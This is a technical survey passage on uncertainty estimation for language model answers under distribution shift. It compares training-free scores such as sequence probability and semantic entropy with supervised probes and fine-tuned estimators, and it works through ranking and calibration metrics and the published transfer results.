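# Supervised and unsupervised uncertainty estimators under distribution shift

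## Two ways to score an answer, and what changes in a new domain

A language model's wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as its right ones, so anyone who relies on them needs a separate signal of which to trust. Uncertainty estimation, a branch of machine learning, provides this signal as a number computed from a question and the model's answer. Whoever runs the system can show the number to the user, pass low-scoring answers to a person, or withhold them. There are two types of method. A *supervised estimator* learns to predict correctness from earlier answers with *correctness labels*, which mark each answer as right, wrong or somewhere in between. The labels come from a person, a text-matching metric or another model. A *training-free score*, also called unsupervised, is computed from the model's own outputs or probabilities without correctness labels.

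Supervised estimators learn from labels on a particular set of questions, but a deployed system soon receives questions from outside that set. Researchers disagree about how well the estimators perform on these new questions. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) describe the published evidence as mixed and attribute much of the conflict to differences in how people ran the tests.

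A single question can show how both families work. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) illustrates one of its methods with "Who was the third president of the United States?" and five sampled answers: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again, and George Washington. Suppose the system returns "James Monroe". The correct answer is Jefferson, so a good method should give "James Monroe" low confidence. The probabilities below are invented.

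### Scores that need no labels

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and assigns each a probability given everything before it. The product of these is the probability of the whole answer. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x).$$

*Maximum sequence probability* (MSP) uses this product as the confidence. If the model gives "James" a probability of 0.4 and then "Monroe" 0.5, the answer has a confidence of 0.2. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) instead defines MSP as an uncertainty, $1 - P(y \mid x)$.

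Every extra token multiplies in another number below one, so long answers score low whatever their merit. *Perplexity* corrects for length by averaging the log-probabilities:

$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\log P(y \mid x)\right).$$

Lower perplexity means more confidence. The answer "James Monroe" has a sequence probability of 0.2 and a perplexity of 2.24. If the model instead writes "The third president was James Monroe", with a probability of 0.9 on each of the four opening words, the sequence probability falls to 0.13, which suggests less confidence, but the perplexity falls to 1.40, which suggests more. Both scores change even though the claim about Monroe is the same, because both formulas combine uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the words around it.

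*Semantic entropy* goes after that problem. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, compute it in three steps. They sample several answers to the same question. They group answers that mean the same thing, using a smaller language model that judges whether each of two answers implies the other. Then they add up the probabilities within each group $c$ and take the entropy, a standard measure of spread, over the groups:

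$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x).$$

Their example is a question about the capital of France. If the model puts 0.5 on "Paris", 0.4 on "Rome" and 0.1 on "London", the entropy is 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, but the entropy over meanings drops to 0.33 because 0.9 of the probability is now on one city. For the third president, the five samples name four different men. Taking each man's share of the samples as his probability gives an entropy of 1.33, close to the maximum of 1.61 for five different answers. This entropy is a score for the question, so it is the same whether the system returns Monroe or Jefferson.

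A simpler group of methods measures *agreement between samples* without using the model's probabilities. These methods rate how similar each pair of sampled answers is, then average the ratings. Among the five presidents, one of the ten pairs matches, so the agreement is 0.1 if a pair scores 1 for the same man and 0 otherwise. In practice, the all-or-nothing match is replaced with word overlap or a model's judgement of whether one answer implies the other. Because these methods need only text, they also work on models that a company offers through an interface that doesn't expose probabilities. They require extra computation because the model has to answer each question several times.

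To compute *P(True)*, Kadavath and colleagues give the model a new prompt containing the question, the five samples and one candidate answer, ask whether the candidate is (A) True or (B) False, and take the probability the model assigns to (A). Some later versions divide this by the combined probability of the two options, so with 0.24 on True and 0.56 on False, Monroe scores 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.30. A related method asks the model to state its confidence as a percentage. P(True) is training-free only if the prompt contains no graded examples. Kadavath and colleagues got their best calibration with twenty such examples in the prompt, which is a small amount of supervision.

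### Estimators that learn from marked answers

Supervised estimators all estimate the probability $p$ that an answer is correct. Training adjusts their parameters to reduce the loss $-[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$, where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This loss is large when $p$ is close to 1 for a wrong answer or close to 0 for a correct one. The estimators differ in their inputs and in how much of the language model can change during training.

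A *probe* changes none of it. Each layer of a model turns each token into a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*, and a probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest probe is logistic regression, $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, which multiplies the hidden state $h$ by fitted weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and uses the function $\sigma$ to map the result to a number between 0 and 1. For the Monroe answer, $h$ might be the hidden state at the last token of "Monroe". Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, instead use a small neural network on features from the last layer. Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, fit logistic regression to 2,560 activations at the last token of the prompt, so their probe would estimate the chance of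 an error on the presidents question before the model had generated "James Monroe".

Fine-tuning changes the features themselves. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) reduces the number of parameters to train. It freezes each large weight matrix $W$, adds to it a product of two thin matrices, $BA$, and trains only $B$ and $A$. Kapoor and colleagues use rank 8, which for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix means training 65,536 new parameters and leaving the original 16.8 million fixed. One of their two LoRA estimators puts a small classifier on the adapted features, as a probe would. The other asks the model a multiple-choice question about whether the answer is correct and trains it to put its probability on the right option.

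The predictor can be a different model from the one that answered. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil et al., 2025) defines a *correctness model* broadly, as any system that estimates the probability that a response is correct, given the question and the response. The paper's main example is a separate language model, Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned with LoRA on the graded answers of eight models. Its input is text containing the question, the response and the name of the model that wrote the response. Such a predictor could give the answer "Monroe" a low score because its own parameters encode that Jefferson was the third president, regardless of the answering model's hidden states.

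Some methods fall between the supervised and unsupervised families. A Mahalanobis distance, for instance, measures how far a hidden state lies from the centre of a set of training examples. Its basic form requires example inputs for fitting, but no correctness labels.

### Ranking and calibration

People want a confidence score to give right answers higher values than wrong ones, and they want those values to match how often the answers are right. Five made-up answers are enough to compute the usual measures of both.

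| Answer | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes |
| B | 0.8 | no |
| C | 0.7 | yes |
| D | 0.4 | yes |
| E | 0.2 | no |

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With three correct answers (A, C and D) and two wrong ones (B and E), there are six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. A scores higher than both B and E, while C and D score higher than E but lower than B. The correct answer scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

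The *prediction-rejection ratio* (PRR) follows what an operator would do with the score. Discard the least confident answer, note the average quality of what remains, discard the next, and carry on. Then compare the area under the resulting curve with that of an oracle, which discards the worst answers first, and with that of random discarding:

$$PRR = \frac{AUC_{\text{score}} - AUC_{\text{random}}}{AUC_{\text{oracle}} - AUC_{\text{random}}}.$$

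| Answers kept | This score | Oracle | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.703 | 0.870 | 0.600 |

If we use the average height in place of the area, the PRR is 0.103 / 0.270, or 0.38. Discarding at random gives a PRR of 0, discarding perfectly gives 1, and a negative value means worse than random.

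PRR can change when AUROC does not. Suppose the wrong answers were third and fourth in the ranking instead of second and fifth. The AUROC would still be four out of six, but the PRR would rise to 0.57, because mistakes near the top of the ranking lower PRR the most. PRR also works with graded quality scores. AUROC requires right-or-wrong labels, so for a summary or a translation someone has to pick a cut-off on a quality scale, and Vashurin and colleagues complain that researchers have chosen these cut-offs quite arbitrarily.

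Calibration is the other requirement. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with a hundred predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8: about eighty should be right. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts $n$ answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

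$$ECE = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|.$$

Splitting the five answers at a confidence of 0.5 gives two bins. The upper bin has a mean confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.67, and the lower bin has a mean confidence of 0.30 and an accuracy of 0.50, so the ECE is 0.16. With a single bin, the ECE would be zero, because mean confidence and accuracy across all five answers are both 0.6. ECE values from papers that bin differently are therefore hard to compare.

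Halving every confidence, to 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.10, leaves the order unchanged, so AUROC is still 0.67 and PRR is still 0.38. But the mean confidence is now 0.30, compared with an accuracy of 0.60, and the ECE nearly doubles, to 0.30. Something like this happens in new domains. Kadavath and colleagues trained a predictor on trivia that reached an AUROC of 0.93 on arithmetic, but its probabilities there were badly calibrated. This would not affect an operator who only discards the tenth of answers with the lowest confidence, but it would affect one who relies on a stated confidence of 90%.

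When a score ranks answers well, calibrating it is simple. Platt scaling, one of the methods that Guo and colleagues review, passes the raw score $z$ through $\sigma(az + b)$ and fits only $a$ and $b$. If $a$ is positive, the ranking cannot change. Fitting these two numbers requires correctness labels, even for training-free scores, which are training-free only in how they rank answers. For example, a perplexity of 2.24 can't be converted to a probability of being correct until someone has checked how often answers with that perplexity are right.

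### What shifts when the domain changes

*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat et al., 2023) defines a domain as a joint distribution $P(X, Y)$ over inputs and outcomes, and a domain shift as a change in that distribution. For a confidence estimator, $X$ is its input feature, such as a hidden state or a sequence probability, and $Y$ is whether the answer was correct. The joint distribution factors into $P(X)$, how often each feature value occurs, and $P(Y \mid X)$, how often an answer with that feature value is correct, and a domain shift can change either one.

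*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) describes the standard kinds of shift. In *covariate shift*, only the inputs change. The new questions produce hidden states that were rare in the training set, but a given hidden state still implies the same chance that the answer is correct. The estimator can then be adapted by reweighting the old training examples by how common each would be in the new domain, which requires only unlabelled questions. This works as long as the two sets overlap, but the estimator has to extrapolate where the training set had no examples.

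In *concept shift*, the relation between a feature and correctness changes. For example, a probe might put a positive weight on a direction in the hidden state that is active when the answer is a famous name. Famous names are usually right on easy history questions, but on questions written to catch people out, the famous name is the tempting wrong answer, so the same activation should lower the confidence. Retraining must correct for this change, which no number of unlabelled questions can reveal. According to the review, adaptation in this case is impossible without labelled data from the target domain.

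*Prior shift* is a change in the base rate of correct answers, and it can be large. A single model's error rate ranged from 6.2% to 71.5% across the nine medical collections that Jafar and colleagues assembled. If right and wrong answers each look the same as before and only their proportions change, the shift harms calibration but doesn't change how the answers rank. By Bayes' rule, the odds that each answer is correct are multiplied by the same factor, the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. For example, if accuracy falls from 80% to 40%, the base-rate odds fall from 4 to 0.67, and an answer that deserved a confidence of 0.8 now deserves 0.4.

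Real shifts mix all of these, and it is hard to tell which one caused a probe to fail. Stacey and colleagues report that even when a linear probe fails to transfer between two datasets, probes trained and tested on the same dataset still do well. They conclude that the information about correctness is still present but that its relation to the hidden states has changed. The same pattern could also occur without concept shift, if the relation is curved and each linear probe fits only the part that its own dataset covers. In both cases, the weights learned on one dataset are wrong for the other.

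Training-free scores have no fitted weights that might fail to transfer, but they can still become less reliable in a new domain. MSP ranks answers well only where answers with higher sequence probability are more likely to be correct. That relation can weaken, for instance when answers are longer and their probability depends more on phrasing.

### Kinds of shift and ways to test them

Experimenters manipulate $P(Y \mid X)$ indirectly, by changing something about the questions. They can change the subject, for example from history to medicine, or the answer format. Kapoor and colleagues train on multiple-choice questions and test on open-ended ones, and the reverse. A change of dataset keeps the task but draws the questions from a different source, for example replacing a trivia collection with another set of short questions. This usually also changes the subject, answer length and error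 rate somewhat. The largest change is to the task itself, as when an estimator trained on answers to questions has to rate summaries. Kapoor and colleagues also test on questions that have no known answer, where confidence should be low throughout.

How severe a test is depends just as much on the estimator's training data. Stacey and colleagues order five training protocols by how far their data is from the test data. They keep the amount of training data constant, so a drop in performance cannot be due to having fewer examples.

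| Protocol | Training data, if the test set is the trivia collection TriviaQA |
|---|---|
| In distribution | TriviaQA's own training questions |
| Leave-one-out | A mixture of other datasets, from the same task and from a different one |
| One dataset, same task | A single other question-answering dataset |
| Several datasets, different task | Summarisation datasets |
| One dataset, different task | A single summarisation dataset |

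*Leave-one-out training* is the easiest of the four tests outside the training distribution, since the training mixture probably contains something that resembles the test set. Sometimes the resemblance is too close. Jafar and colleagues found 29 near-duplicate pairs of questions between two of their medical datasets, both of which drew on the same licensing exam, so leaving out one while training on the other is hardly a test on unseen material.

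### Two ways to count the loss

Suppose an estimator scores 90 on its home domain and 75 on a new one. It has lost 15 points, and the natural reading is that it transfers badly. Calderon and colleagues argue that this number alone can mislead, and propose a second. Write SS for the score when training and testing both use the source domain, ST for training on the source and testing on the target, and TT for training and testing on the target. Then

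$$\text{Source Drop} = SS - ST, \qquad \text{Target Drop} = TT - ST.$$

The Source Drop is an estimator's score on its training domain minus its score on the new domain. The Target Drop is the score of an estimator trained on the new domain minus the original estimator's score there. In their example, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C, so its Source Drop is 15 in each case. A model trained on B scores 80 on B, so the Target Drop there is 5. A model trained on C scores only 70 on C, so the Target Drop there is −5. C is a hard domain, and training on it would not have helped. The two drops always differ by the gap in difficulty between the domains, SS − TT, where SS is the source-trained model's score on the source domain and TT is the target-trained model's score on the target domain.

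The two drops are equal when averaged over every ordered pair in a set of domains, because each domain is the source as often as it is the target. For a single pair, they can have opposite signs. The Target Drop is the better guide to how much new labels would help, but computing it requires a labelled training set in the target domain, which a new deployment lacks. It also depends on the quality of the predictor trained on that set. If only a handful of the target's answers are wrong, that predictor has few errors to learn from, and outperforming it means little.

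A training-free score has no source domain, so its result on a dataset doesn't depend on where the supervised estimator was trained. Its Target Drop is therefore zero by construction, and any fall from one dataset to another reflects the datasets. To judge whether a supervised estimator is still worth using in a new domain, we have to compare it with the training-free score on the same new questions. Neither drop is enough, because an estimator can fall from 0.85 to 0.75 and remain the best option, or fall from 0.75 to 0.70 and end up behind MSP.

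Kuhn and colleagues wrote in 2023 that supervised approaches "seem to be unreliable out-of-distribution" and that unsupervised uncertainty "may also help" with the difficulty. They did not test this. Their experiments compared semantic entropy with other training-free scores on two question-answering datasets, and they cited plots by Kadavath and colleagues for the weakness of supervised methods. Those plots cover one kind of predictor, trained on trivia. Its probabilities were badly wrong on other tasks, but its ranking carried over in part, and did so better in larger models. Their expectation is therefore a hypothesis that, on questions from outside the training data, a training-free score will separate right answers from wrong ones better than a supervised estimator does, even if the supervised estimator was better in its training domain. Evidence against it would be trained estimators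 keeping their lead in a new domain, or training-free scores falling to chance there.

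## Fine-tuning a model on its own graded answers

The early case for supervised estimators rests mainly on three sets of experiments from 2022 to 2024. In each, researchers trained a predictor on a model's automatically graded answers and tested it on a different kind of question. All three teams reported that the predictor retained at least some of its skill on the new questions. The strength of this evidence depends on how different those questions were and on whether a training-free score would have done as well.

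### Predicting whether the model knows

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. Unlike P(True), P(IK) is computed from the question alone, before the model writes an answer. They added a value head, an extra output that turns the hidden state at the question's last token into a probability, and fine-tuned it together with the whole model.

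The training labels came from sampling 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and comparing the text of each answer with the reference. A question that the model got right 20 times out of 30 went into the training set as 20 copies marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know". If the head assigns probability $p$ to "I know", the total loss on those copies is $-[20\log p + 10\log(1-p)]$, which is smallest at $p = 2/3$. The head therefore learns to predict how often the model answers a question correctly.

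One 52-billion-parameter predictor trained on trivia alone, and another trained on trivia, arithmetic, Python functions and LAMBADA, a set of passages with a word missing. Neither trained on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The table gives AUROC and the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower Brier scores are better, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

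| Test set | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia predictor ranked arithmetic questions better than trivia questions, so its Source Drop on arithmetic is negative. This is probably partly because the arithmetic set ranges from one-digit sums to problems like 622 × 363 − 596, which makes it easy to tell which ones a model will get wrong. The predictor trained on arithmetic still did better than the trivia predictor on this set, by 0.059.

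The trivia predictor gave low confidence to nearly every LAMBADA passage, and its Brier score of 0.431 is far worse than a constant 0.5 would have earned. An operator who withheld answers below some fixed confidence would have withheld almost all of them, including the many correct ones. Training on all four tasks fixed this, but LAMBADA was one of those tasks and so was no longer a new domain.

GSM8K is the only row where the broader predictor was also tested on an unfamiliar task. There, it had an AUROC 0.128 higher than the trivia predictor's. It was also better calibrated, though it was overconfident on these problems, while the trivia predictor was mostly underconfident. Both Brier scores overstate how good the predictors are, because the model failed most of the problems and a low predicted probability of success was usually close to correct.

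P(IK) also changed sensibly when the prompt included extra information. It was 18% for a trivia question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013. Putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%, although the predictor was trained only on bare questions. On GSM8K problems, good hints raised P(IK) more than misleading ones did, and hints taken from a different problem lowered it.

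These results show that a trained predictor can beat guessing on new tasks, but not whether it can beat a training-free score, because Kadavath and colleagues didn't compare the two. In an appendix, they tested two training-free scores, the average token loss (the logarithm of perplexity) and the entropy of 200 sampled answers. Both partly separated known questions from unknown ones. On a set of programming problems, though, entropy became less informative as models grew, because the larger models wrote many different correct programs.

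### A classifier on a frozen model's features

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) made the missing comparison in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*. They left the language model unchanged and trained a random forest, a classifier that averages the votes of many decision trees, on numbers taken from the model.

Twenty of these numbers summarise the model's probabilities. They include the highest, lowest and average entropy over tokens, the same three measures of the tokens' negative log-probability, and several measures of spread. The researchers computed each once over the question and once over the answer. The full version of the forest also uses middle-layer hidden states at the last token of the question and the last token of the answer. For LLaMA2-7B, these add 8,192 numbers, too many for a modest training set, so the researchers kept the 300 most closely related to correctness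 by three statistical criteria.

The training-free scores were the average and worst values of token entropy and token probability, semantic entropy, and the model's own stated confidence. Three models were each tested in distribution on four tasks (trivia, questions about a supplied passage, translation and multiple choice). In all twelve cases, the full forest beat the best training-free score, by between 0.016 and 0.204 in AUROC. If anything, this comparison favors the training-free scores, because the best one varied and someone without labels would not have known which to pick. For example, average token entropy was clearly the best on Gemma-7B's translations but was 0.017 below the best score on the same model's answers about passages.

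For the transfer test, Liu and colleagues swapped TriviaQA with CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages. TriviaQA tests recall and most of its answers are one or two words long, while CoQA tests reading and its answers vary in length. The table shows AUROC for the full forest.

| Model | Tested on | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset | Best training-free score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
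| Gemma-7B | TriviaQA | 0.882 | 0.861 | 0.862 |
| Gemma-7B | CoQA | 0.762 | 0.730 | 0.725 |
| LLaMA2-7B | TriviaQA | 0.897 | 0.881 | 0.773 |
| LLaMA2-7B | CoQA | 0.807 | 0.764 | 0.603 |
| LLaMA3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| LLaMA3-8B | CoQA | 0.769 | 0.725 | 0.716 |

The Target Drop, the gap between the two trained columns, is small, between 0.011 and 0.044, and Liu and colleagues call the transfer robust. But for Gemma-7B and LLaMA3-8B, the lead over the best training-free score was already small, and the swap removed most of it. The remaining lead was at most 0.010, and in one case the trained score fell slightly below the training-free one.

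LLaMA2-7B is the exception, with a lead of more than 0.1 on both datasets after the swap, but the training-free scores performed strangely poorly on this model. On TriviaQA, the probability of the answer's least likely token gave an AUROC of 0.565, against 0.857 for Gemma-7B and 0.838 for LLaMA3-8B. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and it is unclear how much of the forest's advantage would remain on a model with more ordinary probabilities. The comparison on free-form answers also leaves out MSP.

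The other transfer test used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Liu and colleagues trained on 40 subjects and tested on the other 17, then did the reverse. Each answer is a single letter, so MSP is the probability of the chosen letter. Gemma-7B's forest beat the best training-free score by about 0.08 in both directions. LLaMA3-8B's forest led by 0.037 and 0.012, and LLaMA2-7B's by less than 0.01. Switching to new subjects within the exam reduced these leads little, but some were small to begin with.

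If the answering model is closed, the forest can take its features from a second, open model that reads the question and the answer. For Gemma-7B's answers, this version beat every training-free score in distribution, with 0.879 against 0.862 for the best of them on TriviaQA and 0.737 against 0.725 on CoQA. After the swap, it fell behind on both, at 0.842 and 0.702, which is the one clear reversal in these results. Liu and colleagues describe their approach as an upper bound on what unsupervised methods can reach. That can't be right once the questions change, although the results support their advice to retrain or recalibrate after a large shift.

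### Letting training change the features

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the model itself has to be trained, because prompting it for its confidence is not enough and frozen features usually aren't either. They used LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat version of each. Each model answered about 20,000 questions sampled from 16 public benchmarks, which covered school science, common sense, reading comprehension, mathematics and logical inference. The main test was MMLU, which was not among the 16.

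Grading was easy for multiple-choice questions. For open-ended ones, Kapoor and colleagues removed the answer options and had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare each answer with the reference. They checked this grader against their own judgement in five MMLU subjects. Its accuracy estimates were off by 8.7 percentage points on average, and by 14.8 in both anatomy and elementary mathematics. GPT-4's average error was 4.5 points, but they kept the cheaper model to save time and money. Since the same grader marked the training and test answers, a trained estimator could gain a slight advantage over a training-free score by learning the grader's biases.

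They compared the frozen probe, LoRA with a small classifier and LoRA with a prompt. Fine-tuning on nothing but right-or-wrong labels can pull a model far from where it started, so the two LoRA designs also pay a penalty for drifting. Write $p_0$ for the base model's next-token probabilities along the target answer, $q_\theta$ for the tuned model's, and $m$ for the average of the two. The training loss is then

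$$\text{loss on the labels} + \kappa\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,KL(p_0 \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,KL(q_\theta \,\|\, m)\right],$$

where $KL$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The bracket is zero when the tuned model predicts text exactly as the base model does. Kapoor and colleagues also tried comparing $p_0$ and $q_\theta$ directly, in either direction, and neither worked as well.

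The penalty improved calibration substantially but ranking only slightly. Averaged over the six models, it reduced ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% and raised AUROC from 70.2% to 71.6%. An estimator that drifts can evidently keep its answers in nearly the right order while its probabilities become badly calibrated, as P(IK) did on arithmetic.

On multiple-choice MMLU, all the trained designs beat the baselines, and even the frozen probe was good enough for that. The competition was respectable, since the probability of the chosen letter ranks answers well and improves as models get better. Open-ended MMLU was harder for everyone:

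- Perplexity told Kapoor and colleagues little about correctness, and better base models did not help.
- For the sampling baseline, they drew ten answers, grouped them by meaning and took the share of probability that went to the returned answer's group. This was fairly well calibrated but ranked answers poorly.
- Asking the model for a percentage gave a ranking about as good as the weaker trained designs, with poor calibration.
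- LoRA with a prompt did best. The frozen probe was clearly behind it.

Stated percentages remained poorly calibrated after temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one fitted constant and leaves their order unchanged. Kapoor and colleagues fitted that constant on 2,000 graded answers from the training benchmarks, so the ECE values on MMLU measure how well calibration carries over to a new dataset. Fine-tuning mattered more than the quality of the underlying model. With prompting alone, the best base model, from a group that included LLaMA-3, ranked its answers much less well than the fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B, the weakest of the tuned models. The method needed only about a thousand of the 20,000 labels to beat the simpler baselines.

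### New subjects, new formats and questions without answers

Kapoor and colleagues then looked at particular shifts. The training mixture had far more science and humanities questions than MMLU, and almost none from the social sciences. They estimated this with a classifier trained on ten questions from each MMLU subject. LoRA with a prompt still performed about as well on social science as on the other groups of subjects. A gap in subject coverage seems to do little harm, at least when it is this size and among exam questions.

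Transfer from open-ended to multiple-choice questions was easier than the reverse. From multiple-choice to open-ended questions, the frozen probe did not transfer well, but LoRA with a prompt did, and it even outperformed a probe trained on open-ended answers. This may be because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter and the competing options are listed in the question, so training on such answers doesn't require a probe to use the features that mark a wrong name or a muddled sentence.

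The questions with no known answer came from SelfAware, a dataset that also contains answerable ones. The fine-tuned estimators assigned lower confidence to the unanswerable questions than the untrained True/False prompt did, and stayed calibrated on the answerable ones.

The largest change of task was to programming, which is not in any of the 16 benchmarks. The models wrote Python solutions to 62 easy problems from a coding site, and test cases determined which solutions were correct. The baseline is again the untrained True/False prompt.

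| Model | Correct out of 62 | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, LoRA with prompt | ECE, untrained | ECE, LoRA with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 | 56.9% | 80.0% | 41.0% | 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 66.2% | 85.1% | 70.2% | 21.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 | 47.1% | 70.2% | 52.7% | 56.1% |

AUROC rose substantially for all three models, but these gains are based on very few programs. LLaMA-2 7B solved only two problems, so its AUROC of 80% only describes how those two programs ranked against sixty failures. Calibration improved greatly for Mistral 7B and got slightly worse for the other two. An ECE of 46% for a model that is right 3% of the time means that its typical confidence was close to 50%, which is far too high to be useful to users.

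### Difficulty or correctness

An estimator can predict correctness without examining the answer. If it has learned that the model usually gets organic chemistry questions wrong, it can give those answers low confidence and be right most of the time. For the question about the third president, such an estimator would give "James Monroe" and "Thomas Jefferson" the same score. It might still have a good AUROC over a whole test set, because the model answers hard questions wrong more often. But it has learned only which kinds of question are hard, and these may be different in a new domain.

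Kapoor and colleagues tested what an estimator can learn from the question alone. In the training set, they replaced each of the model's answers with a wrong option for the same question but kept the original correctness labels. For example, if the model had correctly answered "Thomas Jefferson", the altered example might pair the question with "George Washington" and still carry the label "correct". Because the new answer has no bearing on the label, the estimator can only learn to predict the label from the question.

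This estimator did about as well as a frozen probe trained on the real answers, but much worse than LoRA with a prompt trained on the real answers. So much of the available signal is about the questions, but the best design also learns something about how answers fit the questions.

Another experiment by Kapoor and colleagues makes the frozen probe look even weaker. They trained classifiers on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model produces to represent the meaning of a text. On open-ended MMLU, classifiers trained on two general-purpose embeddings, one of them from OpenAI, did roughly as well as probes on the hidden states of LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B. The embeddings contain no information about the answering model's internal computation, so the probes' performance here can be explained without assuming that they detect what the model privately knows. However,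 this probe used the last layer, and Liu and colleagues found that middle layers generally gave better features.

Experiments with pairs of models also suggest that much of what these estimators learn is not specific to one model. Mistral 7B was better at predicting which of LLaMA-2 7B's answers were correct than LLaMA-2 7B was. Kadavath and colleagues had looked for self-knowledge more directly, using two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture and different pretraining text. They picked out the trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly:

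| | A's average P(IK) | B's average P(IK) |
|---|---|---|
| 650 questions that only A got right | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 questions that only B got right | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model was more confident about the questions it could answer, so the models have some self-knowledge. But the differences were only 0.054 and 0.069, even though the questions were chosen because one model knew the answer and the other didn't. Both models were also trained to predict A's record and, separately, B's. They did equally well at predicting A's, with an AUROC of 0.863 each, while B was better at predicting its own, at 0.872 against A's 0.846. P(IK) mostly measures general difficulty, which is perhaps unsurprising because it is computed before there is an answer to evaluate.

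Liu and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary. In their tests, features of the question alone did not carry enough information, and adding the question's hidden state to the answer's barely changed the results, so their random forests were evidently using the answer.

Learning to recognize difficult questions can help a predictor transfer to new tasks. Some signs of difficulty, such as an obscure name or a long multiplication, apply almost everywhere, and a predictor that learned them from trivia could use them on arithmetic. Transfer is harder on material like LAMBADA, where a passage of fiction with a missing word resembles neither an easy trivia question nor a hard one.

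### How far from home the tests were

The broadest claim in this early work, that estimates from fine-tuning generalise to new subjects and formats, depends heavily on MMLU. Three of the 16 training benchmarks in Kapoor and colleagues consist of multiple-choice science questions, and several others also use answer options, so MMLU is a new dataset of a familiar kind. In the ordering by Stacey and colleagues, it would count as leave-one-out training, the mildest shift they test. The format does change, but the estimators were still judging answers to exam questions. Only the programming test involves a different task, and it has 62 problems.

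The choice of baselines also favoured supervision. For the changes of format, the unanswerable questions and the programming problems, Kapoor and colleagues used only one training-free baseline, the True/False prompt without examples. It was a weak one, with an AUROC below 50% on Mistral 7B Instruct's programs. They had a stronger score for multiple-choice questions, the probability of the chosen letter, but left it out of the comparison across formats. On open-ended MMLU they included perplexity and sampling. Sampling took so much computation that they picked its settings arbitrarily, and their version scores one group of answers instead of computing semantic entropy over all of them.

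A later retest also raises doubts about the ranking. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, built training sets by the same procedure for four newer models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and trained the competing methods for the same number of steps. The test sets were again MMLU and a harder version of it. They report that fine-tuning in the style of Kapoor and colleagues often calibrates well but does not consistently have the highest AUROC. LitCab, a much lighter supervised method that trains a single linear layer to adjust the model's output scores, could rank answers well without changing the model's features, but its calibration varied between model families.

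## Training a probe on the model's uncertainty instead of on correctness

The predictors in the last section all learned from correctness labels, so each could pick up any feature that separated right answers from wrong ones in its own training set. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) also trains a probe, but to predict whether the model's semantic entropy on a question is high or low, and uses the prediction as the confidence score. A *semantic entropy probe* (SEP) is hard to classify as supervised or unsupervised, because it has fitted weights that may be wrong for a new domain, but nobody has to mark answers to fit them.

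The probe also takes less compute to run than semantic entropy, because it needs at most one answer per question, rather than the five to ten sampled answers that semantic entropy usually needs.

### From ten samples to one hidden state

Kossen and colleagues build the probe as follows:

1. The model answers a training question greedily, taking the most probable token each time. They store the hidden state at a chosen layer and token.
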